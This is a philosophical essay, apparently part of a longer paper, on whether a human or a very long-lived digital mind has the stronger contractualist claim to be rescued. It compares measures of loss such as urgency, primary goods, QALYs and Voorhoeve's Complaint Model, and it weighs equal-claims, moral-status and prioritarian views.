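If we measure loss by the share of a life that is lost, a mouse that dies at birth loses as much as a child who dies at birth. Scanlon's contractualist might exclude the mouse because it can't weigh reasons, but she can't exclude every short-lived creature on that ground. Imagine a digital mind that reasons as well as H and will run for only one day. If it needs rescuing after its first minute, it stands to lose 99.9 per cent of its life. By this measure, the rescuer would have to let H die so that the digital mind could have the rest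 of its day.

### Urgency

Another possibility is to compare the kinds of interest at stake. Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, called a standard for comparing people's interests subjective if it relies only on the preferences of those affected, and objective otherwise. He argued that subjective standards give counterintuitive results about whose claims are most urgent. His example was a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man may care more about the monument than about eating, but that doesn't make his claim to help with building it as strong as a claim to help with getting enough food.

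This would protect H in many conflicts. Suppose D is content, and more electricity would make it blissful, adding 1,000 units to its life. H needs the same electricity for a kidney machine. Measured in units, D's claim is 25 times as strong as H's, but H needs the electricity more urgently.

Scanlon's later lecture supports this way of thinking, though its arguments weren't meant to protect humans from digital minds. He doubts that people have a general duty to promote strangers' wellbeing. They owe strangers more specific things, such as relief from pain and distress when providing it isn't too burdensome. People's wellbeing also depends heavily on the aims they adopt, which are largely their own responsibility to choose.

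An objective standard is less helpful when both H and D face death. They have the same kind of interest in staying alive, so their claims are equally urgent, and the rescuer might toss a coin. But the standard can also take account of how much life is at stake. Most people would think it relevant that one patient would live for another forty years and the other for a week. If the rescuer counts years, D's million years again give it the stronger claim.

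A contractualist could count years only up to a normal human lifespan. D would then ask why its eighty-first year should count for less than its eightieth, and "because humans don't usually live that long" is a weak answer. Scanlon conceded that the reasons for using objective standards seem "inconclusive and possibly circular". By 1996 he thought a moral argument could start from moral assumptions, provided it didn't assume the principle it was supposed to justify. A limit chosen to make H win fails even that test, because it assumes that H should win.

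### Resources and primary goods

Rawls measured people's shares by what he called primary social goods, which Scanlon lists as income and wealth, powers and liberties, and the social bases of self-respect. On this measure, two people can have the same share even if one is much happier and more successful. Rawls was trying to identify what social institutions are responsible for providing, and he left the rest to individuals.

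Measuring losses in primary goods seems to protect humans from super-beneficiaries, because D would have no claim to more dollars even if D got a thousand times as much happiness from each one as H did. But ignoring what each gets from a dollar can also hurt humans, who are expensive to keep alive. Shulman and Bostrom consider a universal basic income that goes to digital minds as well as humans. If digital minds reproduced quickly, an equal payment would have to fall below what a human needs to survive, though it would still be enough for a digital mind. H and D would then be equal by Rawls's measure, even though H was starving and D was comfortable.

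The economist Amartya Sen proposed looking at what people are able to do and be, such as staying healthy and taking part in social life. H could claim more than an equal payment on this basis, since she needs more to stay healthy. But D could reply that it can do a great deal that she can't.

Primary goods don't settle whom to rescue either. Death would take everything from either H or D, so in one sense their losses are equal. If the rescuer adds up the income and liberties that each would have had over a lifetime, D loses up to 25,000 times as much, depending on how long it would live. Rawls designed the measure for institutions that divide up goods over time, and it has no obvious application to one rescuer with one boat.

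D also has a contractualist objection to leaving wellbeing out altogether. Darwall, in *Contractualism, Root and Branch*, quotes Scanlon as explaining that welfare matters in his theory because a person could reasonably reject a form of argument that gave her welfare no weight. If H can raise this objection when her welfare is at stake, so can D.

### Giving preferences an equal say

Economists often infer the strength of someone's preferences from her choices between gambles. If H is indifferent between 20 more years for certain and an even chance of 40 years or immediate death, then 20 years lies halfway between death and 40 years on her scale. But her choices would fit the scale equally well if every number on it were multiplied by ten. They therefore show how strong her preferences are relative to one another, but not relative to D's.

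Shulman and Bostrom discuss methods that avoid this by giving each agent's preferences equal weight. In the simplest version, each agent's worst outcome gets a 0 and its best gets a 1. If H and D both want survival most and death least, each loses exactly 1 by dying, and D's million years make no difference.

The scale has to cover more outcomes than those of the options being compared. Otherwise, a person who would get a headache under only one option would lose a full point, the same as someone who would die. With a longer list of outcomes, the headache takes up only a tiny part of the scale.

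Shulman and Bostrom object that a digital thermostat might then have as much say as a psychologically complex mind. A contractualist can exclude thermostats because they don't weigh reasons, but excluding a very simple reasoner would be harder. Suppose such a reasoner can just about understand a principle and wants only to keep a certain room at 20 degrees. If the only way to heat the room were to let H die, it and H would have equal claims.

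They also point out that these methods ignore the emotional signs people use to judge how much they and others want something. A contractualist could take emotional depth and mental complexity into account, and H would then have a much stronger claim than the simple reasoner. But D might be more complex than H and feel more deeply, which would give it a stronger claim than hers.

Shulman and Bostrom's last complaint is that powerful agents might not accept a system that gave them no more weight than the weak. One could set the weights by bargaining power, which would help humans as long as they had more of it, but they think this comes "perilously close" to the view that might makes right. A contractualist like Scanlon can't set the weights this way, because he asks what people could agree to without being forced.

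### Whether a complaint is about the loss or the level

All these measures assume that H and D complain about what they lose. Scanlon notes that an objection could instead get its strength from how badly off the person would end up. The Complaint Model, which philosophers generally credit to Parfit, combines the two. As Voorhoeve defines it in *Should Losses Count?*, a person can reasonably reject a distribution of wellbeing if her complaint against it is larger than anyone else's complaint against any alternative. Her complaint is larger the lower her level of wellbeing would be and the further it would fall below the best level available to her.

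In one of Voorhoeve's examples, a council can either improve the park where Bob walks his dog or remove a wall that blocks Ann's view of the sea. If it improves the park, Ann will be at 49 and Bob at 52. If it removes the wall, Ann will be at 79 and Bob at 48. A council that cared only about whoever was worst off would improve the park, because the worst-off person would then be at 49 rather than 48. Under the Complaint Model, Ann can object that she stands to lose 30 units and Bob only four, and that these losses would leave them at about the same level.

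Voorhoeve measures complaints by giving each level of wellbeing w a moral value v(w) that rises more and more slowly as w increases. A person's complaint is v(her best available level) − v(her actual level). If v is the square root, Ann's complaint is 1.9 and Bob's is 0.3. If Bob were desperately badly off, at 0 when he could have been at 4, losing the same four units would give him a complaint of 2, which would outweigh Ann's.

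If the levels are lifetime totals, H's complaint is √80 − √40, or about 2.6. Young D's is about 994 and old D's is about 969. Including the level reduces D's advantage from 25,000 to 1 to less than 400 to 1.

Voorhoeve rejects the model because of how it counts losses. He imagines 900 islanders with a disease that steadily worsens and kills them after 1,000 days. A treatment stops the decline but doesn't reverse it, and the doctor has to drive along a one-way coastal road to deliver it. If she takes the road called Alpha, she reaches the first islander on day 1, the second on day 2, and so on until day 900. If she takes the road called Omega, she reaches the last islander first, on day 2, and everybody else two days later than by Alpha.

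The last islander would wait 898 days longer under Alpha, and nobody else would wait more than two days longer under Omega. His complaint is by far the largest, so under the Complaint Model the doctor should take Omega. But the waits would then run from 2 to 901 days instead of from 1 to 900, so the person at each place in the queue would wait a day longer than the person at that place under Alpha. Voorhoeve thinks the doctor should clearly take Alpha.

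He considers adding complaints together, which gives the right answer. But adding up losses of moral value is just a roundabout way of maximising total moral value, so the Complaint Model would collapse into prioritarianism. (With only H and D to consider, it makes no difference whether the rescuer adds complaints or looks for the largest, because only one of them has a complaint against each option.)

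Voorhoeve does defend the model against the economist Bertil Tungodden's objection that it violates transitivity. The model can rank a second option above a first, a third above the second, and the first above the third. Voorhoeve replies that if losses matter, an option really does change when its alternative changes, because people lose something different. He thinks this makes the model inconvenient to use but doesn't refute it.

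He concludes that it may be better to ignore losses and compare positions. He defends Anonymous Pareto, a principle that ranks positions from worst off to best off and favours one distribution over another if it is better for at least one position and worse for none, regardless of who occupies them. He admits that a related case is less clear. If a third road let the doctor treat the last islander on day 1 and everyone else one day later than if the doctor took Alpha, the waits would run from 1 to 900 days on both roads. People he asked disagreed about whether the last islander's large loss should decide which road the doctor takes.

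H fares better against old D if only levels count. If the rescuer saves H, the worse off of the two ends up with 80 units, and if the rescuer saves old D, the worse off ends up with 40. Anonymous Pareto doesn't settle this choice, because saving old D makes the better-off position far better but the worse-off position worse. H can still complain that her level would be lower than old D's. She can't make that complaint against young D, because whichever of them dies will have 40 units. The survivor will have 80 units if the rescuer saves H and 1,000,040 if the rescuer saves young D, so Anonymous Pareto favours saving young D.

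H could object that she was never in a position to get the million units. But the last islander could make a similar objection, because he could be treated only near the front of the queue or at the very back. Voorhoeve answers that the places open to each person are a matter of luck and give nobody a special claim. How much wellbeing a being can have also seems to be a matter of luck.

Tossing a coin might be fairer. The philosopher Frances Kamm, whom Voorhoeve discusses, imagines Ann and Bob drowning in different places, with a rescuer who can reach only one of them. Charlize can swim ashore but will catch a cold unless the boat goes Bob's way. Kamm thinks the rescuer should ignore the cold and toss a coin between Ann and Bob, whose claims are equal. Voorhoeve replies that if a chance of rescue is itself a benefit, Anonymous Pareto doesn't rule out the coin, because tossing it improves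 the worst-off position. H and young D would both die with 40 units, so a contractualist who looked only at levels could toss a coin between them. But she would have to treat D's further million units as irrelevant, which is much harder to justify than ignoring a cold.

### Six verdicts

The table applies each measure of loss to H and D. For time-relative interests, it assumes that each of D's years is as good as a good human year and that the relation to the future weakens by 1 per cent a year.

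| Measure | H's loss | D's loss | Whom to save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total wellbeing | 40 units | 1,000,000 units | D |
| Time-relative interests | About 33 units | About 100 units | D, unless a move to new hardware soon ends its interest |
| Share of a possible life | 50% | 99.996% if young, 99.9% if old | D |
| Urgency | Her life | Its life | Either, or D if years count |
| Primary goods | All she has | All it has | Either, or D if lifetime holdings count |
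| Equal say for preferences | Her whole scale | Its whole scale | Either |

Time-relative interests and urgency have the best independent support. McMahan used time-relative interests to explain why a fetus loses less by dying than a young adult does, and Scanlon used urgency to explain why a hungry man has a weaker claim to help with building a monument than to help with getting food. Neither explanation depends on whether H's or D's claim prevails. Total wellbeing also has independent support, because losing more of something good is usually worse. Primary goods have their own rationale, but it concerns what institutions should provide and doesn't easily extend to rescues.

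The argument for using shares or equal-say scaling is that nobody knows how to compare wellbeing between very different minds. This is a serious problem if D's years are supposed to be a thousand times as good as H's. But if D would live a million years much like H's, a common scale already exists, and a contractualist would need some other reason to use either method instead.

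## Whether a greater capacity for wellbeing gives a stronger claim to be saved

Even if D would lose far more than H by dying, D may not have the stronger claim to be rescued. Perhaps everyone who wants to go on living has an equal claim to do so, however much life she has left and however good it would be. If so, the rescuer should toss a coin between H and D. Health economists and their critics have argued about this view since the 1980s, because hospitals face a smaller version of the same choice whenever two patients need one heart.

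### Equal claims to the rest of one's life

Health economists measure the benefit of a treatment in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as one, a year in poor health as less than one, and being dead as zero. Beckstead and Ord, in *Bubbles under the wallpaper*, give the example of blindness, which commonly has a weight of 0.5, so 20 years without sight count the same as ten in full health. A health service that maximises QALYs spends its money where each pound buys the most QALYs.

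Harris (1987), in *QALYfying the value of life*, accepts using QALYs to choose between two treatments for the same patient. If she would rather have one healthy year than three years of severe discomfort, doctors should give her the healthy year. But her preference doesn't commit her to thinking that doctors should let her die and give a stranger one healthy year when they could give her the three uncomfortable ones.

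Harris imagines seven patients who will all die without treatment. Six of them would gain a year each, and the seventh, George, would gain seven years from an operation that costs five times as much as treating any one of the others. George's operation costs less per year gained, so a health service maximising QALYs puts him first. Harris objects that this gives no value to the lives of the other six.

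Harris's positive argument is in an earlier book, *The Value of Life*, which Holm quotes at length in *The Contested Value of Life* (2024). Harris argues that people who want to go on living all place equal value on their own futures, which he calls "the rest of our lives". That future is much richer for some people than for others, but nobody knows how long it will last, and anyone whose life is deliberately cut short by others suffers the same injustice, whether at 17 or at 70. Holm remarks that Harris doesn't always make clear whether the injustice is equal because the lives have equal value, or the other way round.

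H can say all this to D. Harris admits that his own life would be better if he had more health, money, friends, lovers and years ahead of him, but he denies that lacking them makes him less worthy of treatment. H can likewise deny that lacking a million years makes her less worthy of rescue. But part of Harris's argument depends on nobody knowing when they will die, and in the example the forecasts are certain. Harris would have to add that even a known difference in the length of life remaining doesn't matter, which is the point in dispute.

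He also objects that using QALYs creates "double jeopardy". If an accident has left someone paraplegic, saving her life produces fewer QALYs than saving someone who would recover fully, so her first misfortune becomes a reason to inflict a second. H could similarly complain that the rescuer is abandoning her because she has the bad luck of a human lifespan. In *Against “Saving Lives”*, Chappell (2015) replies that a patient's previous condition plays no part in the calculation. If treatment would restore her to full health, being worse off beforehand would raise her priority. When treatment can do little for her, he thinks people should be outraged at the unfairness of the world, not at a policy of helping patients as much as possible.

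### An hour against seventy years

Harris's critics point out that saving a life only postpones death, for much longer in some cases than in others. Edlin, McCabe and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding Harris' understanding of CEA*, cite Cubbon's case of two babies. One can live only another hour, in acute suffering, and the other would have seventy happy years. If only the number of lives saved counts, doctors should try as hard to save the first as the second. *QALYs and the original position*, a set of Pomona College course notes on the dispute, mentions tossing a coin to decide whether a heart goes to someone who would live another month or someone who would live another forty years.

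Harris's partial answer is that a few more hours or days may not be worth having, and that dying patients can usually recognise this, especially if the delay would mean that someone else dies. But he leaves the decision to the patient, and adds that even a short time can matter greatly to someone who has farewells to make. If the patient with a month left wants the heart, Harris still seems committed to tossing a coin.

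The same rule could hurt H. A digital mind with an hour left to run might want that hour as strongly as H wants her forty years, and H would then have only an even chance of rescue. She would presumably want length to count in that case. If she also wants it not to count when she is compared with D, she has to explain why it stops mattering somewhere between an hour and a million years.

Holm also asks how to count rescues. During a polio epidemic in Copenhagen in 1952, people pumped air into patients' lungs by hand, in shifts. A child who couldn't breathe had her life saved again each time a new person took over. D would be an extreme case, since over a million years it would need a great many repairs, each preventing its death. Someone who counts lives saved can't easily say whether keeping D going saves one life or ten thousand. Counting the years gained avoids this problem but gives D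 the stronger claim.

Chappell thinks Harris has confused the worth *of* a person with the worth of more life *to* that person. Harris himself quotes the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's example of a parent with two children and one dose of a drug. One child is dying of a disease that only makes the other uncomfortable. Tossing a coin would not show the children equal concern. Chappell applies the same reasoning to deaths. If a drug can give Alice twenty more years or give Brian and Cody five each, he would give it to Alice, because she has more to lose than the other two together. A disabled patient may object that she too would lose everything if she died, but Chappell answers that "everything" can be a larger loss for one person than for another.

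Chappell adds up Brian's and Cody's years. A contractualist wouldn't do that, but would reach the same verdict by comparing Alice's twenty years with each man's five. If losses determine the strength of claims, the contractualist must side with D against H for the same reason.

H might appeal to an exception that Chappell allows. Chappell says that if two children want a rare toy and one would enjoy it somewhat more, a parent might fairly toss a coin, because neither child is harmed by going without. Perhaps D's later millennia are more like the toy than the drug. But Chappell thinks an early death is better understood as a harm, and D could say that it faces an early death.

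### Choosing without knowing who you are

Singer, McKie and colleagues defend QALYs in *Double jeopardy and the use of QALYs in health care allocation* by asking what rules people would choose behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where they don't know how the rules will affect them. In one of their cases, Otto would live for 20 years with a new heart and Richard for 38. They argue that self-interested choosers would want the heart to go to whoever had the greatest interest in having it.

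Pomona College gives the expected outcomes for someone who has an even chance of being either patient: 19 years if Richard gets the heart and 14.5 if the doctors toss a coin. For H and D, the figures are 500,000 units if the rescuer saves D and 250,010 if she tosses a coin.

Harris replied that everyone has an equal interest in continuing to live, so a chooser behind the veil has no reason to prefer one patient's survival to the other's. He also objected that people behind a veil might choose something unjust, such as slavery.

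A Scanlonian contractualist has a separate reason to distrust the arithmetic, which adds H's and D's prospects together as if a single chooser faced both. H has no chance of living D's life. If the rescuer saves D, H gets nothing, and it is no consolation to her that she would have taken the gamble if she hadn't known whether she was H or D.

This objection removes an argument for saving D, but it doesn't show that H's claim is as strong. Fairness might also require a weighted lottery instead of a coin toss, with each individual's chance depending on how much she would gain. If the chances were proportional to the units at stake, H would have 1 chance in 25,001.

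### Surveys on whose life to save

Many members of the public agree with Harris, up to a point. Nord (1993), in *The relevance of health state after treatment in prioritising between different patients*, studied Norwegians' views on whether to save a group of dying people who would then be healthy or an equally large group who would then be moderately ill. Everyone saved would live for the same number of years, so QALYs favour the first group. Nord's subjects instead tended to emphasise that the lives were equally valuable and the patients equally entitled to treatment. His sample was too small for firm conclusions about policy.

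*Trading people versus trading time* compared two ways of asking people to value life with paraplegia. In a time trade-off, participants shortened one friend's life in perfect health until it seemed only as good as another friend's 50 years with paraplegia. In a person trade-off, they decided how many people with paraplegia a treatment would have to cure of a life-threatening infection to be as good as curing 100 healthy people. The researchers used the time trade-off answers to predict a median of 130 for the person trade-off, but the actual median was 100. In the person trade-off, 91 per cent valued the two groups equally, although only 25 per cent of the time trade-off answers had implied this.

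These answers are some evidence against Chappell's diagnosis. Most participants seem to have thought that paraplegia makes a life worse for the person living it, but they still refused to count it against anyone who needed rescuing. They don't appear to have confused a person's worth with the worth of her future. They may have thought that the worth of someone's future shouldn't decide who lives.

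Other respondents were much more willing to discriminate. *The Intensive Care Lifeboat* asked members of the public to choose between critically ill newborns competing for intensive care. Most favoured the baby with the better chance of survival, the longer life expectancy, the less severe disability or the cheaper treatment. A majority chose to toss a coin in only one scenario, where the babies' life expectancies differed by one year.

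The size of the difference may explain some of this disagreement, since respondents were more likely to choose the greater benefit when the gap between the babies was wider. The kind of difference may matter too. *Cost-Effectiveness and the Distinction Between Quantitative and Qualitative Disability Discrimination* distinguishes giving someone lower priority because she would live for fewer years from doing so because each year would be worse, and argues that each needs its own justification. Nord's question varied only the quality of the years. The surveys therefore support H's claim most if D would have 40 superb years. They support it least if D would have a million ordinary ones, because if most people stop tossing a coin once two babies' prospects differ by much more than a year, they would probably not toss one between 40 years and a million.

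Nord, Pinto and colleagues (1999), in *Incorporating societal concerns for fairness in numerical valuations of health programmes*, proposed a rule that fits the more egalitarian answers. When a treatment extends the life of someone who is disabled or chronically ill, each extra year should count as one, provided she would rather live it than be dead. If the rule covered digital minds, and no year could count for more than one, a version of D with 40 years left, each 25,000 times as good as one of H's, would count for 40 units instead of a million, the same as H.

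Beckstead and Ord show a problem with this. In their example, two 20-year-olds, Alice and Beth, have a fatal disease, and the clinic can treat only one of them. Alice would live for 45 years but go blind. Beth could have either 60 years blind or 35 years in full health, and she prefers the 35. It seems wrong to choose Alice's 45 years over Beth's 60, pointless to give Beth the 60 when she wants the 35, and discriminatory to choose Beth's 35 healthy years over Alice's 45. Anyone who accepts all three judgments has circular preferences among the options.

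The same thing can happen with H and D. Suppose H would live for 40 years, and D could have either 60 years at a human level or 35 years that are each ten times as good. D prefers the 35 better years. A rescuer who counts years but ignores their quality must save D while the 60-year option exists, and can then give D the 35 years. If the 60-year option disappears, the rescuer must save H instead, even though nobody was going to use that option. Beckstead and Ord imagine a similar case in which a doctor is about to inject Beth when an unwanted vial falls and breaks, so he puts down the syringe and treats Alice instead.

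Voorhoeve defended changes of this kind on behalf of the Complaint Model by arguing that what someone loses can depend on what else was available. That defence doesn't work here, because D's best option is the 35 superb years whether or not the vial breaks, and its loss is therefore the same.

Harris can avoid circular preferences by ignoring length of life as well as quality, and tossing a coin between Alice's 45 years and Beth's 60. Beckstead and Ord find this absurd if the rule holds no matter how large the gap in years is. They think people are most likely to accept either discrimination by quality of life or circular preferences.

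### A line above which all persons are equal

H needs a reason for equality that doesn't depend on how much anyone has left to lose. McMahan offered one in his two-level account of the wrongness of killing (*The Ethics of Killing*, 2002). On this account, how wrong it is to kill an animal or another being below the level of persons depends on its interest in going on living. Killing a person, however, is wrong mainly because it fails to respect her worth, which is equal to that of every other person. This explains why murdering a woman of 80 seems no less wrong than murdering a woman of 20, although the older woman loses much less.

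However, the account is about killing, and the choice between H and D is about whom to save. Someone can think it equally wrong to murder a younger or an older patient and still give the last donor heart to the younger one.

Philosophers usually defend equal worth by saying that it depends on passing a threshold. Rawls compared this kind of property to being inside a circle. Some points are nearer the centre than others, but all are equally inside. If persons are equal because they can all reason about how to live, a brilliant person is no more of a person than a slow one.

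Below the threshold, though, mental capacities seem to matter a great deal. People commonly explain why a dog matters more than a worm, and a human more than a dog, by comparing what their minds can do. So it looks suspicious if capacities stop making a difference just at the human level. Shulman and Bostrom raise a similar doubt when they ask how moral status varies with the size of a mind. They think it would be a coincidence if human-sized minds produced the most status for the resources they use.

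A contractualist can defend a threshold better than most people can. She sets it at the capacity to understand and weigh reasons, because receiving a justification and objecting to it require that capacity. A digital mind could cross this threshold easily, and so can a human with very modest abilities, so it isn't set at the human level. Exceeding it by more makes no difference to the justification someone is owed, just as a client who is bad at arithmetic is owed as honest an account of her money as a client who is good at it. D may understand moral principles far better than H does, but nobody owes H less of a justification because of that.

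But this only gives H and D an equal right to have their complaints considered. A man who would break a finger and a woman who would lose a leg have that right equally, and contractualists still side with the woman. The threshold makes H's complaint as strong as D's only if we add that all losses of life above it are equal, which is Harris's view again.

### Stronger interests and higher status

The human H could lose to the digital mind D either because D has more at stake or because D's interests count for more. We can model the strength of a claim as s × L, where s is the individual's moral status and L is what it would lose. If H would lose 40 units and D would lose 1,000,000, and both have a status of 1, their claims are 40 and 1,000,000, and D wins as a super-beneficiary. If D would also lose only 40 units but had a status of 2, the claims would be 40 and 80, and D would win as a super-patient.

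The philosopher Shelly Kagan holds a view of this kind. As Shulman and Bostrom report it, the weight of an interest depends partly on the status of whoever has it, and status depends on psychological attributes and potentials. A digital mind could have these to a superhuman degree. Humans also differ in them, so a familiar objection is that the view makes some humans count for more than others. Kagan proposes in reply that working moral rules should recognise only a few broad levels of status. Ordinary humans would then share a level, perhaps with digital minds slightly cleverer than they are. But this would not protect H against a mind whose attributes exceeded hers by as much as hers exceed a dog's.

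Allen Buchanan argued in 2009 that there is no moral status higher than that of persons. He thought that enhancement could greatly increase people's abilities without raising their status, and that nobody had said what a higher status would consist in. Agar replied with an argument from induction. Stones have no moral status, sentient animals have some, and persons have more, so it would be surprising if the series ended with persons, who drew it up. He thought humans' inability to describe a higher status was only weak evidence against one, because a mouse couldn't describe personhood. Douglas also found Buchanan's response inadequate, but he argued that beings with a higher status needn't make the overall distribution of protection from harm any worse.

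Agar's series is rather short to generalise from, and contractualists have a further reason to resist it. For them, the weight of a complaint comes from how a principle would affect someone's life. If D asked for double weight because of the kind of being it is, and not because of anything that would happen to it, H could fairly ask why she should accept that. D might cite some capacity that she lacks, but it would also have to show her why that capacity makes the same loss matter more.

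H therefore has a good defence against super-patients, but it doesn't work against a super-beneficiary that claims only equal status. To win by status, H would need a status more than 25,000 times as high as D's. Shulman and Bostrom recommend a principle that would rule this out for many minds: if two beings have the same functions and the same conscious experience, and differ only in what they are made of, they have the same moral status. An exact emulation of H's brain would then have the same status as H.

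### The precedent humans have set with animals

Humans already win nearly every conflict with animals, and many people explain this by saying that a human has more to lose. *Humans are utility monsters*, an essay from an online forum, argues that people who object to Nozick's utility monster live as one themselves and give almost no weight to the wellbeing of other creatures. When engineers plan a hydroelectric dam, nobody adds up the harm to the squirrels in the valley. If somebody objects that humans are far more intelligent and emotionally complex, the essay replies that a real utility monster would have these same traits.

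The essay is about totals, but its argument also applies when comparing two individuals. Suppose a rescuer can save either H or a mouse with two years left, each a tenth as good as a good human year. H would lose 40 units by dying, and the mouse would lose 0.2. If H deserves rescue over the mouse because her loss would be 200 times as large, then D, whose loss would be 25,000 times as large as H's, seems to deserve rescue over H even more.

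H might answer that the mouse was never in the comparison because it can't weigh reasons. So she never had to claim that the larger loss wins, and D can't hold her to that rule. This answer is consistent, but it is weaker if contractualists allow trustees to object on behalf of creatures that can't weigh reasons. The mouse's complaint would then be in the comparison, and the obvious way to defeat it would be to say that the mouse has little to lose.

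H could also appeal to McMahan's two levels. The size of the loss could matter when at least one party is below the threshold between them, but not when both are above it. H could then rank herself above the mouse without ranking D above herself. But she would have to defend the threshold and show that it applies to rescues as well as killings.

A contractualist cares about H's loss because H can object to it, and D can object to its own loss too. So she can't respond to D the way one reader of the essay responded to the utility monster. He asked why he should care how much utility the monster gets, since even vast pleasure is a fact about the monster that other people are free to value or not.

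H could also concede that humans have perhaps been far too quick to put themselves ahead of animals, and ought to flood fewer valleys. But that concession would not be large enough to escape the comparison with D. Someone who gave animals' losses their full weight would still save H before the mouse, and if their reason was that H had more to lose, they would have to save D before H.

### A utility monster in agony

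In *Negative Utility Monsters*, Chappell argues that the idea of one being outweighing everyone else is not absurd in itself. He imagines a being called NUM (for "negative utility monster") that lives for an extremely long time, can't be killed, and suffers terribly at every moment. There is also a large pile of resources that nobody owns yet. Anything in it that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare NUM a year of torture. Chappell thinks it very plausible that NUM should get the whole pile.

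He then considers a harder case, in which humans would have to give up resources they already hold, and die as a result, to relieve the rest of NUM's suffering. For simplicity, he supposes that humanity has only a few years left anyway, with no later generations. He admits it is much less obvious that people must sacrifice themselves, but he finds the view defensible. Those who reject it may be unfairly favouring whoever happens to own the resources at the start.

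Pairwise comparison gives the same answer as Chappell about the unowned pile, without adding anything up. Each time somebody hands out part of the pile, NUM's complaint about going without is stronger than any human's. Anyone who finds this acceptable can't also hold that a single being's interests must never prevail over everyone else's, so H can't dismiss D just because D's stake is abnormally large.

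Chappell gives two explanations of why Nozick's original monster seems so much worse. The first is that people fail to imagine it. They are told that it gets enormous benefits, but they picture a creature that is already happy and becomes slightly happier, and they rightly refuse to sacrifice anyone for that. Stretching the benefits over a very long life doesn't fully solve this, because the extra years may add little value. Chappell thinks it would be irrational to exchange fifty more good years for an even chance of a hundred more or immediate death. Perhaps the main projects of a life fit into a normal lifespan, and the years after that are a minor bonus.

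An extreme version of that gamble tests whether D's million years are worth a million units to D. If they are, D should be indifferent between another 40 good years for certain and a 1 in 25,000 chance of the full million. Almost everyone would readily take the 40 years. This may only show that people dislike risk, and D could have projects that take ten thousand years. But if it shows that the extra years are worth less than a unit each, D's loss is much smaller than it looked. It would still be larger than H's as long as the extra years were worth anything at all.

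The second explanation is that people care more about helping those who are worse off. NUM is the worst-off being in existence, while Nozick's monster starts out neutral or happy. Chappell notes, citing the philosopher Theron Pummer, that this concern could allow for a "Priority Monster", a being so badly off that the slightest relief for it would justify great harm to everyone else. The concern also doesn't clearly distinguish D from NUM, because young D would have had only 40 units in its whole life if the rescuer let it die.

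Unlike NUM, D wouldn't suffer. Its death would be painless, and it is asking for more good life, not for relief from agony. Relief from agony does seem to have a special urgency, so NUM's case seems to tell us little about D's. But this doesn't favour H, because her death would be painless too and she is also asking for more good life.

A referee gave Chappell a case in which even NUM's claim looks less decisive. NUM is at −220, and nine others are at −200. Each of ten resources would relieve two points of suffering for NUM or one point for anybody else. Giving NUM all ten would bring everyone to −200. Giving out one each would leave NUM at −218 and the others at −199, and some people prefer this. Chappell disagrees, because he thinks it unfair to treat someone with greater needs the same as everyone else. Those who prefer to share might say something similar about H and D. Although a rescuer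 can't divide a rescue between them, she can toss a coin to give each an equal chance of it.

### Preferring humans

Many people would save H without any of these arguments, because she is human. *Humans First* (Caviola, Schubert, Kahane and colleagues, 2022) reports six studies on whether people put humans before animals because they think humans have more advanced minds or because they favour their own species. Most participants still put humans first when the researchers described the animals as having equal or greater mental capacities.

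Other things being equal, participants gave more weight to individuals with more advanced minds, but they treated mental capacity as more important for animals than for humans. Many also thought that members of any species should put their own kind first. Others seemed to think that humans have greater value no matter who is judging.

H can't use the second of these attitudes unless she can explain where the greater value comes from. Participants who count mental capacity against animals but overlook it in humans seem to be applying a double standard, which suggests bias. Some of them may also not have believed the descriptions. It is hard to picture an animal with a mind more advanced than a human's, and a digital mind that could argue with its rescuer might be easier to take seriously.

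The view that everyone may favour their own kind is more promising, because it needn't imply that humans are better than anyone else. Shulman and Bostrom point out that states already do this when they are more generous to their own citizens than to foreigners who are poorer and could benefit more. But they warn that people have used similar arguments to justify oppressing other human groups and abusing animals, and ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would be like a doctrine of racial supremacy.

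H should also be wary of the principle for her own sake, because it would allow a digital rescuer to choose D just as it would allow a human rescuer to choose her. If digital minds came to do most of the rescuing, as they might if they were faster and more numerous, she would be better off under a rule that required rescuers to ignore what kind of being they were saving.

A rescuer could instead favour members of her own community. Shulman and Bostrom think some such principle is probably needed to defend how most people and states give most of their aid to their own groups. But digital minds may belong to those communities too, as advisers, administrators or personal assistants. If D had worked beside the rescuer for years and H lived on the other side of the world, the principle would favour D.

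## Extra weight for the worse off

H needs a rule that would still favour her if her rescuer were a digital mind. One candidate gives more weight to whoever is worse off, whatever kind of being that is. Old D will have had 1,000 units even if it dies today, while H will have had 40. H could argue that someone who has had so little should come first.

Under Parfit's Contractualist Priority View, the worse off people are, the stronger their claims and their grounds for rejecting a principle. He found a weaker form of this view in Scanlon's 1998 book, which compares someone in great pain with someone in slight pain. Scanlon thought the first person's worse condition strengthened her claim to relief, even if a helper could do more for the second. Parfit wanted Scanlon to give this consideration more weight and to drop the individualist restriction. A contractualist can give it more weight and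 still keep the restriction, because H's level of wellbeing is a fact about H alone, and she can cite it without speaking for a group.

### Worse off in absolute terms, or worse off than a rival

Prioritarianism is the usual name for giving extra weight to the worse off. Soto (2024) explains in *Three Kinds of Prioritarianism* that philosophers most often treat it as a way of ranking outcomes by their sum of weighted benefits. Someone who compares claims pairwise does not add up benefits, but she can use the weights to decide how strong each claim is.

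Lange (2016), in *Restricted Prioritarianism or Competing Claims?*, compares two ways of giving extra weight to the worse off. Under restricted prioritarianism, which Andrew Williams proposed, the strength of a claim depends only on how much the claimant would gain and on her absolute level of wellbeing. Under the competing claims view, which Marc Fleurbaey, Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve developed, it depends on how much she would gain and on how well off she is compared with the people whose interests conflict with hers.

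Lange tests these views with a case about twins. A parent will have either Anne and Betty or Chloe and Daisy, with equal probability. On a scale where 1 is full health, Anne and Chloe would each be at 0.5 without treatment and 0.7 with it. Betty would be at 0.2 and Daisy at 1, and no treatment would help either of them. Before the birth, the parent must move either to the coast, where doctors could treat Anne, or to the mountains, where they could treat Chloe. Lange thinks the parent should choose the mountains, because Chloe would be worse off than her sister, while Anne would be better off than hers. Restricted prioritarianism can't explain this, since Anne and Chloe have the same level and the same possible gain. The competing claims view can't explain it in its current form either, but Lange argues that its defenders can modify it to favour Chloe.

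Both views strengthen H's claim against old D. Otsuka and Voorhoeve ask what could justify benefiting a better-off person when an equal benefit could go to someone who would still not reach the better-off person's starting level. H is in that position, because rescue would bring her to 80 units and old D already has 1,000. But D would gain far more than H. If each of H's units counted k times as much as each of D's, her claim would be worth 40k against D's 1,000,000, so k would have to exceed 25,000 for her to win.

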